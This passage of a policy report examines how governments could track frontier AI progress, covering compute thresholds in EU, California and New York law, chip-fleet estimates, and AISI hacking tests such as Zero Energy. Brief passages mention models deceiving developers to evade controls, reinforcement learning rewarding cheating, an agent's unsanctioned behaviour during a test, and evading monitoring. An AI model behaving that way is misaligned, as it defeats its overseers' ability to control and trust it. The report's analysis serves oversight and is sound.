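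If ideas are the bottleneck, a smaller developer can overtake a larger one, and the size of its chip fleet won't show this in advance. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this case fairly well, since the pace of improvement roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Agents also need chips, but running them seems to cost little compared with the rest of a leading developer's computing. If a thousand researchers each used $7,000 of inference a day, that would cost about $2.6 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of what OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026.

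Most cases probably fall between these two, and the bottleneck can change. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as agents take over other work. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical improvement in 2028 would need around a thousand H100s, only 0.1% of a million-chip fleet.

A feedback loop can speed up progress without lengthening the leader's head start. If two developers have the same resources and one is three months behind, it reaches each stage three months after the leader, however fast both are moving. But if progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on the capability index, that three-month gap grows from 3.5 points to 7. To increase its lead in months too, the leader needs another advantage, such as more compute.

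Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress can keep accelerating without more staff or training compute only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent per point, though it has been rising. Over a year in which the index rises 14 points, 9 percent per point compounds to a 3.3-fold increase in productivity, and 15 percent to a sevenfold increase. The 9 percent figure depends on engineers' reports of their own speedup, so the true value could be lower.

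They also expect bursts of rapid progress that fade. If two stages of training each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by 45 percent. Further improvements to that stage can save only another 5 percent of the original amount, so progress slows unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

### How rivals catch up

Liberty asks whether the leading developers' private lead compounds faster than their methods spread. Methods can spread quickly. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 pretraining improvements that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, and it could use the other twelve without paying for the experiments that produced them.

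Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including the results of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. The new employer can then skip those experiments. Meta may have gained in this way from the researchers it recruited before building Muse Spark.

Releasing a model also lets competitors use it for their own research. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Claude Opus 5.5, the model that chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, is available to any customer, so that advantage is not exclusive to Anthropic.

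Developers can slow this spread by publishing less and by holding back their models. Anthropic's redactions had the same purpose, and they suggest that the company believes its rivals could still learn something valuable from its methods and use it quickly.

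## What do compute thresholds in law tell governments?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. These thresholds are an easy way to identify which developers to question, but they give governments little information about unreleased models. Only the EU requires developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. California and New York ask developers about the risks of internal models, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less.

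| Rule | Threshold | Who receives reports | Main deadlines | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | Unclear |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries every three months, incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Department of Financial Services | Risk summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
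| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Federal government | Quarterly, under a proposed rule | Yes |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimated amount for GPT-4, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk", such as a large-scale threat to public health or security. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

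The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission asks developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to estimate the model's total training compute before pretraining starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A notification could therefore arrive months before the model is finished, earlier than any report under the two state laws.

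The developer's notification to the Commission gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the calculation. The developer has to describe the model's abilities only if it wants to argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption. It can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as models above the threshold.

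*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its compute threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of 27 July, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

One notification can cover several releases, because the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after pretraining as work on the same model. Grok 3 and Grok 4 seem to share a pretrained model, so the Commission would probably count them as one. The notification for Grok 3 would then not have shown how much better Grok 4 would be.

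It is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk.

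The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in Texas, and only its researchers in California use it, to help build its next model. If the developer plans to sell the model in the EU later, the European Commission's guidelines call for it to notify the Commission. If it has no such plan, it could argue that the model is a research tool that never entered the EU market, and it might not notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

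### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal models more directly. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. If a developer of such a model had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

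Smaller developers of frontier models don't have to send these summaries, but they must report critical safety incidents. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An unreleased model could cause such an incident as easily as a released one.

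California's SB 53 does not require a developer to report that it has started a large training run or passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. Until then, the state depends on summaries that developers normally send every three months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. A 42-day period would include a quarterly summary slightly less than half the time. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders would not see them.

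New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and name their owners and contacts, but do not have to list their models or chips.

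The new office can write its own rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could perhaps ask for compute figures without passing another law. But the Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it does not cover an internal model developed and used only in California.

### The revoked federal order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about the training, security and safety test results of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement applied whether or not the developer planned to release the model. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

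The order also had a threshold for data centres. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives it as a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Anthropic's Indiana campus was about nine times that size at the end of 2025. Reports on sites like this would have given the government official figures for chip fleets that outsiders now have to estimate. The EU, California and New York laws do not require such reports.

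President Trump has also opposed state regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York's governor still signed the amended RAISE Act three months later.

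### Why governments chose compute

In a 2024 paper supporting compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute is related to a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it cheaply and early, and that outsiders can verify it. Other measures lack at least one of these advantages. For example, benchmarks require a model that already exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

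Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a first filter. A regulator would use it to decide which models to examine, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards each model needs. In its guidelines, the Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable criterion at present.

A compute threshold also spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless, because a university group or a young start-up cannot afford enough chips to reach it. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, argues that compute is a promising basis for regulation because nobody can train a leading model without huge amounts of it.

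For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than flagging a harmless one, since the developer of a harmless model loses only some time on paperwork and testing. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as the EU did. The reason is weaker if crossing the threshold brings expensive duties, or if the regulator has too few staff to look at every model above it.

### How quickly a leading developer passes the thresholds

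The Commission's guidelines let a developer calculate its training compute from its chips, as outsiders do. With one million H100-equivalents at 35 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, a developer performs:

1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

At this speed it takes about four hours to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and 40 hours to pass 10²⁶.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
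|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 days | 4.6 years |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 167 days |
| 615,000 (SpaceXAI, end of 2025) | 6.5 hours | 65 hours |
| 1,743,000 (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 2.3 hours | 23 hours |

A company with a thousand chips would need to use all of them for half a year to pass the EU's threshold, and it could not realistically reach California's. Each of the five leading developers could pass both within three days. The thresholds separate leading developers from small ones, but governments can't use them to tell which of the leaders is ahead.

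The exact compute figures in EU notifications could help the Commission compare leading developers' training runs. But Mertens and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute raises a test score of 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

At $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $80 million. If OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending of $9 billion for 2025 was right, it spent more than $80 million a week on average.

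A developer with enough compute to pass a threshold may still train models that fall below it. If Anthropic counted its compute the way the state laws do, most of its 2026 Claude models are not frontier models in California or New York, and the company would not have to report on their internal use or on incidents involving them. The Mythos and Fable models may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, Anthropic has duties under SB 53, but only for the models above the threshold.

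The EU's lower threshold is better for informing governments. A model could use almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 and still fall below the state laws' thresholds, but not the EU's.

### What a fixed threshold misses

The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If methods become 3.6 to 6 times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ after 15 to 22 months. Cheaper chips lower the cost further. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A fixed threshold that covers every dangerous model when a government adopts it may miss many equally dangerous ones two years later.

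Caputo objected in January 2025 that regulators had assumed larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. Reasoning models were starting to undermine that assumption, and he doubted whether the EU's wording would capture the new methods. Both state laws now include reinforcement learning in the compute total. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

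Counting operations can still understate the resources used for reinforcement learning. If a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 35 percent of peak 8-bit speed, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold. If the chips instead spend most of that time generating attempts at tasks and reach only 10 percent of peak speed, they perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the threshold. The developer pays for the same amount of chip time in both cases.

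None of the thresholds counts the compute that a model uses after training. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once to produce its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. A developer with that much inference compute can get far more from a model than a customer can, without adding to the training compute that the thresholds measure.

Compute thresholds also leave a gap when a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate private training text, including text it later discards, but not the compute used to train the model that wrote the text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which is 2 percent of the EU's threshold. The new model can gain abilities that took the original developer hundreds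 of times as much compute to produce.

Similarly, the guidelines normally make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the hacking skills of a downloadable model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on the original developer's duties.

A developer could also deliberately stop just below a threshold and lose very little capability. By the Mertens estimate, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would score about 48 percent on a test where a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP scored 50 percent. The EU also allows a 30 percent error in developers' compute estimates. A company that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and still have followed the guidelines.

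There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid the state laws. Better methods are enough to explain it, and the company already publishes long safety reports on its models. A developer that does not want to publish anything is probably more tempted to stay below the threshold.

Regulators would find it hard to catch a company that cheated by a small margin. Published estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from about 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 40. Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders can verify compute, but this applies to an inspector with access to a data centre's records much more than to someone working from public information.

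### How many models will pass

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as training runs get larger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number through 2028. It projects total AI compute, assumes that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training models for release, and divides that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the expected size of the largest training run.

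| Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | about 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. Both forecasts cover only publicly known models. Epoch AI also counts all versions built on one pretrained model as a single model, so a regulator that had to review every version would have more to review than Epoch AI's count.

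Forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now appear to have been too high. Epoch AI's middle projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and probably OpenAI's GPT-5, fell short of that trend. Epoch AI's low scenario of about 10 models by the start of 2027 looks more plausible than it did in 2025. This is a guess, though, because other companies may have trained more models above the threshold.

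The share of compute that Kumar and Manning assume goes to final training runs also looks too high. In 2024, the final runs behind OpenAI's released models accounted for only about 7 percent of its spending on R&D and inference compute. Other developers may use a larger share, but if they keep using more of the industry's chips for experiments and serving customers, fewer models will pass the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected.

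If the forecasts are too high, regulators will have fewer models to review than expected, but there may be just as many dangerous ones. If a leading developer needs less compute to reach the same ability, its model can fall below the threshold without being any safer.

### Thresholds that change

Epoch AI argues that governments will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a very large number of models. The European Commission can change the figure in the EU's AI Act without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the state's law applies to, according to an Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

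A schedule fixed in advance could set a threshold far too high or far too low. If California had raised its threshold 4.5-fold a year from the start of 2025, in line with the earlier growth of training runs, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the start of 2027, more than twenty times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. If the state had instead lowered the threshold sixfold a year to match better methods, it would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cover many models that are far behind the leaders.

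Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to monitor the most capable models, the threshold should rise as leading developers use more training compute. If it is to cover any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability, because the weapon is just as dangerous when better models exist. The Commission has chosen the first purpose. Its guidelines define high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, not as a fixed level.

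Governments could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that about 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that run, and that this number would stay fairly steady through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest training run. Most developers keep the sizes of their runs secret, and the largest may be for an unreleased model. One company could also change other developers' legal duties by training a larger model. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt even though they had not changed. A developer starting a run could not be sure whether the law would apply when the run ended.

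### Rules for companies instead of models

A law could also apply to any company that spends above a set amount on AI development. New York's original RAISE Act came close to this. It applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

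Revenue is a poor test for internal models, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. A well-funded start-up that kept all its models private could train one far above 10²⁶ FLOP and never have to send California or New York a summary of the risks.

Spending on R&D compute would be a better test. It includes experiments, reinforcement learning and models that never reach the public, and the regulator would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, whatever the size of their individual training runs. Companies that own their chips, such as Google, would need accounting rules for pricing the use of those chips, and the regulator would need to adjust the threshold as chips get cheaper.

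A spending test would still miss efficient developers. At their 2025 rates, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well under $400 million a year on R&D compute. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could break into recent versions of Firefox. A government could cover such cases by combining a spending test with a power like the Commission's to classify individual models below the threshold. That power is useful for a model like GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and test, but much less useful for an unreleased model, because the regulator first has to find out that the model exists.

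## Which other signs would warn governments of a more dangerous model?

A regulator that can't rely on training compute could watch for six other signs that a more dangerous model is coming. They differ most in how early they appear. A new data centre can give more than a year's notice but reveals almost nothing about the model. Regulators can learn a great deal from a hacking test, but nobody can run one until a version of the model exists.

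| Indicator | Who holds the data | How early it comes | What it misses | When it gives a false alarm | How a company could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction and power | Builders, utilities, satellite firms | A year or more before the model | Who uses the chips, and for what | The site serves customers or goes to another developer | Rent finished chips, or spread them over many sites |
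| Cloud providers' reports | Companies that rent out chips | When a contract begins | The content of each job, and chips a developer owns | Customer demand grows | Split the work among providers |
| Division of compute | The developer | While research is under way | Better methods, particular skills | Large experiments fail | Label capability research as safety work |
| Pretraining loss | The developer | When pretraining ends | Reinforcement learning, safeguards | The model never gets the later training it needs | Change the test text or how the model formats its output |
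| AI's share of research | The developer | Before the next model exists | Whether the work is any good | Agents write a lot of code of little value | Change what counts as work led by AI |
| Tests of the model | The developer and outside testers | When a version is ready to use | Skills that nobody tests | The test is easier than real targets | Submit a weaker version |

### Buildings, power and rented chips

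Satellite images can reveal a large site while it is still under construction, but they don't show who will use the chips. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, nothing visible from above had to change.

Companies that rent out chips know how many each customer has, when the customer uses them and how heavily. A government that required these companies to report on their largest customers would not have to rely on outside estimates. It would need reports from many companies, because Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers. Google DeepMind mainly uses its parent company's chips, so the rule would also have to cover compute that a company supplies to itself.

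The pattern of chip use over time helps to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Pretraining can keep chips busy day and night for months, while customers' requests rise and fall with the working day. A compute provider could more easily mistake reinforcement learning for running a model for customers, since both consist largely of generating text.

### What the developer knows

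Only the developer knows what each computing job is for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. Each developer would log every job's owner, chips, code and data. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. In one example, work that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of a developer's compute, serving customers 19 percent and other research 4 percent. The developer would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities, so that readers could judge the labels.

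Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use chips outside the logged fleet or mislabel capability research, since both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents, which could still perform 10²⁶ operations in 16 days at 35 percent of their peak 8-bit speed.

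Pretraining loss is closer to the model's abilities, and outsiders could compare it across developers if they could run the models. Ivanov did this for 19 downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on the same code, web pages and other text, all newer than the models' training data. He then corrected for differences in how the models split text into fragments. An evaluator could do the same for a closed model only if the developer gave access to the probabilities the model assigns to text.

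The share of research done by AI gives governments warning of the next model, perhaps before its training has started. But Anthropic's figure of 26 percent depends on what the company counts as research led by AI. Staff surveys are also weak evidence, and METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down, so a change would not necessarily mean that the models had become more or less dangerous.

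### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an early simulation called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average.

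That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defence practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

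| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

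The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do. No defenders were watching the network, and a company whose staff respond to alarms would be harder to attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

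A test like this can also understate what a model will soon be able to do. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, doubled the first version's success rate on The Last Ones and solved an industrial control network that the first version had failed to solve.

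A moderate improvement in the newer models' skills could have produced the change from no successes to success every time. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and failing any one of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time finishes 3 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99 percent of the time finishes 72 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

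Another set of tests shows a more gradual change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and on easy challenges from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

### What compute data could have shown beforehand

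OpenAI's chip fleet had been growing about fourfold a year, so an outsider could have predicted that the company would have a stronger model in the second half of 2026. That forecast would have been correct but not very useful. GPT-6 Astra scored only about five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain that normally takes about four months. Nobody could have predicted from that gain that the newer model would break into a hardened network every time.

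The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to multiple-choice test scores can't forecast an attack that needs many steps to succeed. With their slope of 0.79, raising the success rate from 5 to 95 percent would take almost 30 million times as much training compute, which is an absurdly large increase.

AISI also underestimated how quickly models would improve, although it had years of test results. It measures how long human experts take to do the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster projection. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy that the institute had "expected this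 range to hold for a lot longer".

Rapid growth in compute could still have given governments a general warning. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy, which developers want for commercial reasons. A government that saw this growth could reasonably have improved its defences without knowing which model would be dangerous or when.

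The first specific warning came from OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

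That was about a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy was probably not ready by then, since AISI began its series of harder networks after the April test and this one took five months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its release, and published the results on 1 December. The public learned of AISI's result almost four months after OpenAI voluntarily published its warning.

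### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants leading developers to use loss to decide when to stop, as well as to track progress. As Kaplan describes the proposal, the companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had weakened its competitive position. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's names an outside body to check whether a company had kept to a limit.

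Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and that developers can change the loss through how they train the model or format the test. A third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov's figures show roughly how much his first objection matters. At a fixed loss, downloadable reasoning models still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 52 percent of the rate for the best such models. If the same held for leading developers, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. At 52 percent of the usual 14 points a year, their models would take eight months to gain five points, about the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Progress might be faster than that, because a developer that could no longer improve pretraining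 would have more staff and chips for reinforcement learning.

A company could also gain time by making its loss look slightly higher than it was. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement, a difference of 0.03 would allow about ten more weeks of training before the company reached the limit. The company might create that difference by choosing less predictable code for the test.

Reinforcement learning may be more dangerous because it rewards results, and a model can sometimes get good results by cheating or deceiving. Researchers cannot yet predict which habits it will strengthen. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, and hope to use it to find the causes of bad behaviour.

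Loss can still be useful. Pachocki proposed using it alongside other measures, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it a natural basis for limits in many schemes. According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative combines measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others. His measures cover more of the danger than loss does, but they would give companies more figures to dispute.

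A limit on R&D compute would avoid one of the gaps, because it would also restrict reinforcement learning. In a companion blog post, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would probably not be enough to make AI safe, and they would use the time to prepare stronger rules. Better methods raised the capability of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and they could still raise capability under such a cap.

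### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to address the problem of trust mainly by letting outsiders work inside the company. In September it said it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how compute is divided.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Amodei also wants new laws to require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself and on the pace of leading models.

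Evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen the August results at the same time as the company's staff. They could also check whether a government is testing the same model the company uses. So far, though, the company chooses the evaluators and sets the terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but it could not disclose the evidence.

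Government testing has its own dangers. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine hacking tests, and in October it described security changes it had since made and others still to come. A tester who switches off a model's safeguards needs to run it on a network it can't get out of.

### Competition law and trade secrets

An agreed limit on capability could look like a breach of competition law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back a better product because customers lose by it. Each company could instead adopt the limit on its own, as Kaplan describes. This is probably safer legally, but a company acting alone can drop its limit as soon as a competitor takes the lead. If companies promise to hold back only as long as the others do, they are close to an agreement again.

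A law would deal with this problem better, since companies that slow down to comply with it are not conspiring. But it would bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, so Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Disclosing these indicators could also expose trade secrets, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. A loss figure or the share of compute used for research shows competitors roughly where a company stands, while a list of its bottlenecks and best methods could save them months of work. A company could publish the figures and show the details only to evaluators who have promised to keep them secret.

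Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and is quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, strongly suspects that the unredacted report by the evaluator METR contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he has no private information. If he is right, METR had the figures at least a month before the public did. Confidential evidence lets an evaluator reach a better judgement, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluator.

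### Capability and risk

All six indicators are better evidence of what a model can do than of how much harm it will cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers' safety policies list capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Good filters can make a model with that skill fairly safe, but it can be extremely dangerous without them.

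Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also harder to misuse in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules on hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. An attacker could still try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent. In practice attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

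A thief could run a stolen model without the company's filters or monitoring, so AISI's tests with safeguards off are probably a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a customer could. OpenAI responded to its August findings by strengthening the protection and encryption of the model's weights and restricting the model's access to networks and tools, none of which an outsider could have seen by counting OpenAI's chips.

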